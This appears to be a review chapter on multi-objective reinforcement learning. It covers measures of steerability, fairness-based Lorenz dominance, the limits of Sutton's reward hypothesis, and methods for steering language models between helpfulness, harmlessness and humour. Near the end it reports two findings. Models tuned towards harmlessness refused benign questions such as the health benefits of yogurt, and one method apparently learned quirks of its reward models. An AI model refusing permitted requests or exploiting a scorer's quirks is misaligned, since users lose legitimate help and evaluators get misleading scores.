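De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared a preference-conditioned PPO agent with an ordinary PPO agent that ignored preferences, in three games. They trained 30 agents of each kind per game, selected the best, and tested them on 30 weightings of the rewards. The ordinary agent had a higher hypervolume in two of the games, including 1.33 against 0.37 in a multiplayer battle game. It played well enough to cover a large area even though users could not change its trade-offs by changing the weights.

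De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that raising the weight always raises the return, and −1 means that it always lowers it. In Tetris, the steerable agent had correlations of 0.87 for completing combinations, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective concerning the snake's death but −0.66 for the one concerning corpses, so users who put more weight on corpses tended to get less of that reward. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design.

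This measure should be used alongside a measure of quality, because a robot could adjust its behaviour in the right direction every time a user changes the balance between speed and safety, yet still be slow and unsafe at every setting.

### When objectives multiply

A designer who tries every weighting in steps of 0.1 needs 11 training runs for two objectives, 66 for three, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. A preference-conditioned network avoids separate runs, but with more objectives it still has to learn how behaviour should vary across a larger range of preferences, which Friedman and Fontaine expect to require more data. In the fruit tree task, both scalarised and envelope Q-learning came close to the optimum with 32 possible solutions but did worse with 128.

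Including a running total for each objective also increases the number of states. If each total can take 21 values, there are 441 times as many states with two objectives and about 86 million times as many with six. Methods that combine gradients also have to calculate one for each objective, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. He and colleagues avoid most of this computation by replacing the exact problem with an approximation that needs no extra gradient calculations.

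Even two objectives can produce a very large Pareto front if the agent makes many decisions. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in which each of N decisions has two options and every combination gives a different Pareto-optimal result. Ten decisions produce 1,024 results, and twenty produce more than a million.

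Their solution is to search for fewer policies. They consider problems in which each objective is the benefit to a different group of people, and assume that users prefer a fair distribution. To compare two outcomes, they sort each group's benefits from lowest to highest and calculate running sums:

L(v) = (lowest, lowest + second lowest, …, total)

One outcome *Lorenz-dominates* another if its running totals, added from the smallest value to the largest, are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. Suppose two neighbourhoods receive benefits of (8, 0) under one plan and (5, 3) under another. The running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 8), so the second plan Lorenz-dominates the first, although neither plan Pareto-dominates the other. This rule makes sense only when the objectives share a scale, which minutes saved and collisions avoided do not.

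The rule doesn't remove every unequal outcome. The sums for (8, 0) and (3, 4) are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither plan dominates, because (3, 4) has the larger first sum but (8, 0) has the larger total. Michailidis and colleagues also include a setting that relaxes the fairness requirement. Even at the loosest setting, the rule ignores which group receives which benefit, so (4, 2) dominates (1, 3).

They built this rule into a network that takes the current state, a desired return for each group and the number of steps left, and predicts which action to take. The agent learns by imitating its own best episodes:

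1. It picks a stored result that no other result dominates and asks for slightly more.
2. It tries to achieve that return and stores what actually happens.
3. It discards experiences far from the best results, or too similar to others, and trains the network to predict the actions in the rest.

Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on planning transport lines in Xi'an (a grid of 841 cells) and Amsterdam (1,645 cells). They divided areas into two to ten groups by house price. Each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line met. They compared the method with a similar network trained to find the whole Pareto front, and with GPI-LS, which trains policies for different linear weightings.

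In Xi'an, the fairness-based method had a higher hypervolume than the Pareto method with more than four groups, and a higher expected utility with more than six. Above seven groups, the Pareto method's hypervolume collapsed. This is surprising because the Pareto method is meant to find a wide range of trade-offs, while the fairness-based method is designed to ignore some of them. The Pareto method probably did worse because it had too many targets to learn. With ten groups, it ended with more than 60 policies, while the basic fairness-based method kept fewer than ten. The fairness-based method also scored better at every number of groups on a measure that combines total benefit with equality.

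GPI-LS did much worse than either, and Michailidis and colleagues stopped testing it above six groups because its running time grew so fast. They gave every method at most 30,000 training steps, whereas earlier tests of GPI-LS on large problems used more than 200,000. The comparison therefore shows which method learns best from limited experience. With more training, GPI-LS might catch up.

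## Whether one reward can express every trade-off

If Sutton's reward hypothesis is right, a scalar reward can express any trade-off a person might want. The delivery robot's three routes are a small test of this. Route A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and route B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. Suppose a customer wants the compromise, route C, which scores 4 on both.

### Weighted sums and the compromise route

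C never has the highest weighted sum of speed and safety. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, C is always worth 4, while the better of A and B is worth at least 5.

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that nobody should want C. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives, and equal weights make the coin toss optimal. The same argument works for more than three routes. By choosing at random, a robot can achieve any average between the scores of its routes, so the achievable averages form a shape without dents. Every point on the Pareto front of such a shape has the highest score under some set of weights. People who care only about averages, and always want more of each objective, can therefore find weights that make their favourite policy optimal.

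However, other policies may be equally optimal. With equal weights, A and B also score 5, as does any mixture of the two, so the robot has no reason to toss a fair coin when it could always take A. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can never make a randomised policy the only optimal one. For example, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

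The reply fails for a customer who judges each delivery by the worse of its two scores (the ESR criterion), because every delivery chosen by coin toss then scores 0, while C scores 4.

A scalar reward can still serve this customer if the designer adds the running totals to the state, making it an *augmented state*, and sets the reward at the end of the delivery to the worse of the two totals. This makes feedback sparse. The designer can spread the reward out by rewarding each step with the change it makes to the utility, a construction that Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney describe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If the totals are (3, 1), a step that earns (0, 1) raises the worse total from 1 to 2 and receives a reward of 1, while a step that earns (1, 0) receives 0. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final utility. There can still be long gaps between them, since a robot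 that gains only speed in the first half of its trip receives no reward until it starts to gain safety.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues also work out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is everything the agent observes and does. "Every delivery goes by A" describes one prospect, and "a coin toss decides between A and B" describes another. They prove that a Markov reward can match someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms:

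- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They can't find the two incomparable.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each with the same third prospect at the same odds. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
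- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that event.

The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that every complete history has a utility, and that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. This utility is already a single number, but it may depend on everything that has happened. The fifth axiom allows it to be split into rewards for separate events:

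u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is an event, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is the discount factor, which may vary from event to event.

The rule "the worse of the two scores" breaks a different axiom depending on when one applies it. In the first case, it applies to each day's totals, and a day has two deliveries. A single delivery by either A or B is worth 0. After a morning delivery by A, a second delivery by A leaves the day worth 0, while one by B makes it worth 10. The difference in value between A and B is therefore 0 without the morning delivery and 10 after it. No multiplying factor can turn 0 into 10, so the rule breaks the fifth axiom. It satisfies the other four because the person is still maximising an average utility. Adding the running totals to the state fixes the problem.

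Now suppose the rule applies to averages over many deliveries (the SER criterion). Always taking A and always taking B are both worth 0, so the person is indifferent between them. Mixing each half and half with B turns the first into the coin toss, worth 5, and leaves the second as B every time, worth 0. Independence requires the person to be indifferent between these mixtures too, but they prefer the coin toss. Augmenting the state can't fix this, because no assignment of utilities to individual histories produces this ranking, however detailed the histories are.

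### A floor on one objective

Many practical goals involve maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. Csaba Szepesvári presented such goals as a challenge to Sutton's hypothesis in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem.) He suggested that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives.

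Bowling and colleagues show with a small example how a floor breaks the independence axiom. An agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R), and receives two rewards:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the average main reward while keeping the average second reward at 0 or above. Any prospect that meets this floor is better than any that doesn't. Let X be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let Y be LL for certain.

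| Prospect | Average main reward | Average second reward | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Y | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half X, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half Y, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

X is better than Y because only X meets the floor. Mixing each with RR reverses the order, because RR's surplus of the second reward brings Y up to the floor but doesn't help X, which already met it. Similarly, if a courier firm sets a safety floor for its whole fleet, whether it can tolerate one reckless robot depends on how careful the others are.

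The floor also breaks continuity. An equal chance of LR and RR averages (0, 0), which meets the floor, so it is worse than X but better than LL. A lottery between X and LL misses the floor if it gives LL any chance at all, and if it gives LL no chance, it is simply X. So no lottery between them is exactly as good as the prospect in the middle. (The printed version of this example uses RR where LL stands here and treats it as missing the floor, which seems to be a slip, because RR's second reward is 1.)

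A floor on actual results is easier to fit into a single reward than a floor on expected results. Suppose a regulator fines the courier firm in any year in which its robots have more than ten collisions. Each possible year then has a definite worth, the firm's profit minus any fine, and the firm can maximise the average. Independence holds, and the designer only has to include the year's collisions in the state. How much floors count against the reward hypothesis therefore depends on whether people care about expected values themselves or use them as a convenient substitute for limits on actual results.

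### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate study rules that rank policies by their average return on each objective. They prove that, with the environment's states, actions and discount factor fixed, a single scalar Markov reward can rank all the policies in the same order as such a rule only if some linear weighting of the original rewards does too.

The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting less. The return from any Markov reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. If the rule depends only on speed and safety, two policies with the same returns on both must tie, so they must also have the same scalar return. A linear function that can change only when speed or safety changes must be a weighted sum of the two. Skalse and Abate compare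 this with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The robot's routes and mixtures of routes show how three common rules fail the test.

- *Worst case*: rank policies by the worse of their two averages. A and B tie at 0, so a matching reward would have to give speed and safety equal weights. The coin toss would then tie with them too, but the rule puts it above both.
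- *Strict priority*: put safety first and use speed only to break ties. A robot that takes A on 60% of deliveries and B on 40% averages (6, 4). It equals C on safety and is faster, so speed needs a positive weight. With A on 60.1% of deliveries, the averages are (6.01, 3.99), and the rule now prefers C. A weighted sum agrees only if the weight on safety is more than 201 times the weight on speed. With A on 60.01%, it has to be more than 2,001 times. No finite weight is large enough for every mixture.
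- *Threshold*: require an average safety score of at least 3, then maximise speed. Among policies that meet the threshold, only speed matters, so the weight on safety must be zero. Among those that miss it, the rule ranks by safety alone, so the weight on speed must be zero. No single pair of weights does both.

The exceptions are cases where the rule hardly matters. For example, a scalar reward can express the worst-case rule if the same objective has the lowest score under every policy.

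The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer who only needs one policy to rank first can always write a reward that does this, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The reward is 0 when the robot takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. Such a reward can make C the best route, even though no weighting of speed and safety can. But to write it, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the robot no longer needs to discover the policy by learning.

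Skalse and Abate prefer to test the whole ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to look beyond the best policy, but requiring a complete ranking is strict, since a courier firm may not care if the reward puts two useless policies in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose by maximising the best scalar approximation of a multi-objective goal, which matters more in practice than whether an exact match exists.

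They prove a similar result about risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly as returns increase. If γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn an agent's original returns into a utility of this kind across all possible histories. Silver and colleagues nevertheless list attitudes to risk among the things that a scalar reward can represent.

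The two claims are compatible if the state can record the past. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one history leads to each state, so the designer can transform the returns in any way. They don't think this solves the problem with scalar rewards, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments.

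### Sets of acceptable behaviour

A designer may not have a complete ranking in mind. Abel and colleagues consider a simpler goal, in which the designer sorts deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this goal if the optimal deterministic policies are exactly the acceptable ones.

Some goals fail even this test. Suppose a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and the designer doesn't mind which. The four acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. If the state records only the robot's position, a reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go north in one square and east in the next.

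In a smaller example, a robot alternates between two junctions and should turn left at exactly one of them. If "left at the first, right at the second" and its opposite are both optimal, then both turns are optimal at both junctions, so turning left every time is also optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, since the value of a left turn at the second junction depends on what the robot does at the first. They cite later work showing that a better choice of state solves the problem.

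Abel and colleagues also found such failures in randomly generated goals. They built small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike, and less common under a looser test in which acceptable policies have to score higher than all the others but don't have to score the same as each other.

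Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They used it to write a reward for a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Agents trained on the new reward quickly learned one of these policies, while agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour. The new reward had an advantage in this comparison because its designers had already worked out what the agent should do.

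The designer also has to know where the agent will operate. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one town, a designer can list the streets from which a robot could never get back and penalise entering them, but that list will be wrong in the next town.

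Several rewards can express some of the goals that one reward can't. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-junction problem with two rewards and a floor for each. In terms of the robot, a right turn pays (0, 0) and a left turn pays (1, −1). The robot's returns must be at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. With γ at 0.9, the four policies have these returns:

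| Where the robot turns left | First return | Second return | Meets both floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither junction | 0 | 0 | No |
| First junction only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Second junction only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Both junctions | 10 | −10 | No |

The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so the two floors keep the discounted number of left turns between 2 and 8. Having both a lower and an upper limit solves the problem without a second objective that anyone cares about for its own sake.

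Miura proves that several rewards with floors can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same action frequencies as some mixture of acceptable ones. The stricter condition for a single reward with a floor is that no mixture of acceptable policies has the same action frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The two-junction problem fails this condition because an even mixture of the two acceptable policies turns left half the time at each junction, as does an even mixture of "always left" and "always right".

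If all the policies are deterministic, several rewards with floors can always separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided the designer doesn't try to separate policies that behave identically. But the proof may use a different reward for each unacceptable policy. Ten junctions with two possible turns at each give 1,024 policies, so a designer who relied on the proof could end up with hundreds of rewards.

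Vector rewards also have limits. Suppose a firm wants a predictable service and will accept a robot that always takes action A or one that always takes action B, but not one that tosses a coin to choose. The coin-tossing robot's action frequencies are an average of the other two robots' frequencies, so if those two meet the floors on any number of Markov rewards, it does too.

### When safety comes strictly first

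*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines goals that violate only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a person with such a goal ranks prospects by a list of utilities in strict order of priority. The paper extends his result to agents that act over many steps.

They also identify a simple condition, called Safety First, that no scalar reward can represent. It applies when one outcome is so bad that a prospect with any chance of it is worse than every prospect with no chance of it. Two numbers are enough to express this goal. The first is a policy's probability of avoiding the terrible outcome, and the second, which matters only when policies tie on the first, is its expected reward when it does avoid it.

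Under mild conditions, an agent with strict priorities among its objectives has a best policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point, just as with a scalar reward. If the goal has a floor instead, the best policy may have to choose at random and may change with the starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which strict priorities satisfy but floors violate.

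Taken literally, Safety First requires the robot to accept a ten-hour detour that reduces the risk of a fatal crash from two in a billion to one in a billion, and to stay in the depot if that is safer still. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no room for trade-offs may be less common in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose that whenever two deterministic policies have different crash risks, those risks differ by at least 1 in 1,000, and that no two policies differ by more than 10 points of speed. A penalty of more than 10,000 points for a crash then ranks these policies in the same order as a strict priority for safety. The same penalty might be too small in another town, where the differences in risk could be smaller.

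### Do goals that break the axioms count?

Someone who thinks that every coherent goal satisfies the five axioms can accept all these theorems and still believe the reward hypothesis, because they would consider the goals in the counterexamples incoherent. Bowling and colleagues state what the hypothesis requires without affirming or refuting it. They also consider the objection that people often choose irrationally, and reply that how people behave when they pursue a goal is separate from how the goal can be expressed.

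*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* is more sceptical about the axioms. It questions completeness with the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers think have no common measure. It questions independence with the Allais paradox. In the usual version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with nothing on both sides, so independence forbids this pair of preferences. People who hold them may simply value certainty. The paper recommends that researchers keep using rewards but recognise which goals rewards exclude, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

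Some of the five axioms are easier to defend as requirements of reason than others. Breaking the fifth seems sensible, since someone can reasonably want a safe afternoon to make up for a risky morning. Strict priorities are harder to defend where every action carries some risk. Independence is the most contested. Suppose the robot's two objectives are the interests of two customers, and it can serve only one of them each day. Serving either is equally good, but many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to serve the same customer every day. Someone who prefers the coin toss for this reason violates independence if the prospects are described only by who gets served. A defender of the axiom could answer that fairness is part of the outcome, so the designer should include it in the history.

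### Does an augmented state count as a scalar solution?

Sutton's hypothesis involves a received scalar signal but does not limit what the state may contain. Bowling and colleagues observe that if the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough and the hypothesis becomes trivially true. They also let the designer calculate the reward from information the agent lacks, and they propose an augmented state for risk-sensitive goals. Skalse and Abate exclude augmented states by definition, because their scalar problem must have the same states as the original. Their theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a scalar reward with an augmented state can express a non-linear utility of each episode.

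Critics can answer that an augmented state brings the vector reward back in another form, because the designer still has to measure speed and safety separately, keep both totals and apply a utility function to them. This description is fair, but it is compatible with the reward hypothesis, which only requires that the agent maximise one number. The objection is stronger against the claim that scalar rewards are simpler to use.

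*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, including scalar rewards and multi-objective methods. One of them, the *reward machine*, keeps a compact memory of events in a few internal states. It moves between these states as events occur, and uses different reward functions for different moves. A reward machine could solve the grid problem by storing the robot's first direction and penalising any other. But Subramani and colleagues prove that each of five methods, including reward machines and one kind of non-linear utility, can express a goal that the other four can't. Some of the more abstract methods can express everything that the methods below them in the comparison can, but the researchers suspect that no general way of optimising these abstract methods is practical.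 They conclude that no method is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

Augmented states also create a problem after training, when a robot may lack the motion-capture cameras or thermal sensors that measured its rewards. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, so that the robot can keep its totals up to date. They also show how this can fail. Suppose the first step gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the second gives whichever of these the robot chooses, and the utility is the lower of the two totals. A robot that observes its rewards always finishes with (4, 4). The model predicts the average, (2, 2), whichever reward the first step gave, so a robot that relies on it chooses wrongly half the time and has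 an average utility of 2. It would do better to choose a different first step that leads to a certain (3, 3). Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards if the real ones won't be available later.

They present the need for rewards after training as a difference between multi-objective and conventional reinforcement learning. But an agent trained on a single end-of-episode reward would need the same running totals to make the same choices, so it would have the same problem when the sensors were missing.

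## How well separate objectives let users steer language models

Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to train a language model to give answers people prefer. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a word or piece of a word (a *token*). The model receives a reward when the answer is complete. That reward is normally a single number, so training fixes the trade-off between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness before any user types a prompt.

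### One score for each answer

RLHF has two stages. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The language model then learns, usually with PPO, to maximise

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability before this training, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

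Suppose someone asks whether they can drink alcohol while taking a painkiller. Answer A gives detailed figures, while answer B advises them to ask a pharmacist. If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model scores it about 0.85 higher than B. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.2, the policy that maximises the formula gives A 69 times as often as B. The 30% who preferred B would almost never get it. He and colleagues describe this as committing the model to a single average preference that the developer has chosen.

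Separate reward models might give response A 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B 0.4 and 0.9. A user who puts 0.7 of the weight on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness should get A, because its weighted score is 0.72 and B's is 0.55. With the weights reversed, the user should get B, which scores 0.75 to A's 0.48.

### What good steering would show

If a user puts more weight on harmlessness, the answers should become more harmless, whatever the starting weight. One way to check this is *Kendall's tau*, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of settings in the right order, where the higher weight gives more harmless answers, minus the share in the wrong order. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a model with 54 pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order scores 53/55, or 0.96.

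A model's answers can rank in exactly the order the user's weights imply and still hardly differ, so a steerable model should also cover a wide range of trade-offs. It should respond sensibly to weights it wasn't trained on, and its answers for any given weights should be nearly as good as those of a model trained only for those weights. Hypervolume rises with both range and quality, so we can't tell from it alone which of them a method has improved.

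Most experiments on steering score answers with reward models, often the same ones used in training. They therefore measure whether steering changes these scores, which may not match what users mean by "helpful" or "harmless".

### Separate models and blends

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting, using the weighted sum of the rewards as its single reward. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to train models for eleven weightings this way. Because each model is trained for only one trade-off, the set is a useful standard of quality, but training a model for every user is impractical.

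*Rewarded soups*, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one specialist model per objective. For a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, it averages the specialists' parameters in those proportions, so a parameter that is 2 in the helpful model and 6 in the harmless one becomes 3.2 in the blend. The specialists need the same architecture and starting point. Even then, a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, and training doesn't optimise the blend itself.

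Later variants change what the specialists learn or how they combine. *Bone soups* trains each specialist on a mixture, such as 0.7 of one objective and 0.3 of the other, and adjusts the blending to match. When Lee and colleagues tried different mixtures, the range of trade-offs collapsed at some of them, including 0.6, which *Bone soups* suggests as the best. Another variant blends the specialists' predictions for each token of the answer, but it has to run every specialist each time.

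Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how closely a blend matches a model trained directly for the same weights. They used multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains one model per weighting on pairs of answers, without PPO. Its loss is −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, d is how much more training has favoured the more helpful answer than the less helpful one, and m is how much higher the more helpful answer scores on harmlessness, the second objective. With equal weights and d = 0, training pushes towards the more helpful answer about seven times as strongly when that answer scores 2 points higher on harmlessness as when it scores 2 points lower.

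Tsoi and Dönmez trained versions of Alpaca-7B at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, on a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. They then tried to reach five new weightings, either by blending the two nearest models or by using the nearest one, and compared the results with models trained directly at those weightings. On average, the blends differed from the directly trained models by 1.11 points of helpfulness and 1.18 of harmlessness, on the scales of the two scoring models. The nearest models differed by 1.06 and 2.32. Blending therefore came closer on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, and it was far off on helpfulness when the weight on helpfulness was 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of this is chance. They advise training directly at any weighting whose exact behaviour matters.

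This was an easier test for blending than rewarded soups usually faces, because each blend combined two neighbouring trade-offs instead of two extremes.

### One model that reads the weights

A preference-conditioned language model takes the weights as part of its prompt. He and colleagues put a number for each objective before the user's question. Their method combines the weighted sum of the rewards with the aim of matching the requested balance.

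They trained Llama 2-7B on one GPU, using prompts from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. They used eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared the resulting model with separate models, with rewarded soups and with Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers that earned those scores.

| Method | Weightings | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
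|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Separate models | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

The new method beats rewarded soups mostly on range and quality, since both put the settings in almost the right order. The separate models ordered their five settings perfectly, but this is a weak test because a random order of five would be right once in 120 tries, compared with once in about 40 million for eleven. Having fewer settings also tends to lower the separate models' hypervolume, so the table doesn't show that one adjustable model beats a full set of separate models.

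He and colleagues also tested four random sets of weights that were not used in training. Their model's tau stayed at 1.00 in every set for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's ranged from 0.6 to 1. However, the new weights were all close to ones used in training. A weight of 0.37, for instance, is only 0.03 from a training weight.

Steering was less reliable with three objectives. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, so raising the weight on helpfulness would sometimes have made an answer less helpful. RiC did worse on all three, at 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34.

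Training a model to match the requested numbers can penalise it for exceeding them. If a user asks for 0.7 helpfulness and 0.3 harmlessness, and the model reaches 0.7 and 0.8, the extra harmlessness counts as an error, though few users would complain about it. In practice, the matching aim seems to have helped. A version based on Qwen2.5 had a tau of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9 when trained on both this aim and the weighted sum. When He and colleagues trained it only on the weighted sum, these fell to 0.56 and 6.3.

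### Choosing which weights to practise

Lee and colleagues could steer their model well using the weighted sum alone. Their prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. They argue that the choice of weightings used in training matters a lot, because training on a fixed mixture of weightings can neglect the difficult ones.

Suppose 10% of users have preferences that are hard to serve. One policy scores 6 with easy users and 1 with hard users, while another scores 5 and 2. Ordinary training favours the first because its average is higher, 5.5 against 4.7, even though it serves the hard group half as well. Developers can't simply train more often on the hard weightings of the objectives, because they don't know beforehand which ones are hard. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training mostly on near-equal weights worked well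 for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness.

Their method adjusts the mixture during training:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weightings drawn from the current mixture.
2. The method ranks the answers on each objective and shifts the mixture towards the weightings with the lowest weighted ranks.
3. The model answers 64 prompts with weightings from the new mixture and learns from their weighted rewards with PPO.

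Lee and colleagues also started from Llama 2-7B. They used two sets of assistant conversations and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. Panacea, one of the methods they compared against, also trains a single adjustable model, but on a fixed mixture of weightings. The results below are for BeaverTails, a set of conversations that includes many harmful requests. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the setting where it performed worst.

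| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Worst setting, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 |
| Bone soups | At least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 |

The hypervolumes are averages over five training runs and use a different reference point from He and colleagues', so the two tables are not comparable. Lee and colleagues also report that their single model matched or beat the separately trained models on these conversations. This is the best evidence that steering need not reduce quality, although all the models were small and the separate ones had no more training per run than the single model.

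Lee and colleagues then scored the same answers with reward models that were not used in training. Their model stayed ahead, but RiC fell well behind, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the original reward models. The new scores also revealed a fault in one of those original models. At settings that favoured harmlessness, models trained on the other assistant dataset refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", because the original reward model rewarded the refusals. A user who gave harmlessness more weight would therefore have got needless refusals, even if the model followed the weights exactly.

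### Objectives that don't conflict

Letting users trade one objective against another is useful only if the objectives compete. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict before training whether they would, using two measurements. The first is the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives favour different answers in the preference data. The second is the correlation between the objectives across the starting model's answers, which shows whether answers that are better on one also tend to be better on the other.

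They tested seven pairs of objectives, each combining helpfulness with one other. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, in which people scored answers to about 10,000 prompts, and three from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers to about 64,000. They trained Llama 2-7B on the first dataset and Alpaca-7B on the second, then scored the models' answers to 400 new prompts.

On HelpSteer, the measurements worked fairly well. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.98, and both improved at every weighting. Even with a weight of just 0.1 on helpfulness, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.70, and correctness rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Users therefore didn't need a control for trading one against the other. They did face a trade-off between helpfulness and concision, which disagreed on 77% of pairs.

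On UltraFeedback, the measured correlations didn't predict the effect of training. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a correlation with helpfulness of at least 0.81, yet training lowered the score on the second objective at every weighting. The models had started to ramble, and some averaged around 970 words per answer and repeated phrases in nearly every answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez discouraged repetition during generation, the answers shrank by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the shorter answers were really better or scored higher only because the scoring model penalises repetition.

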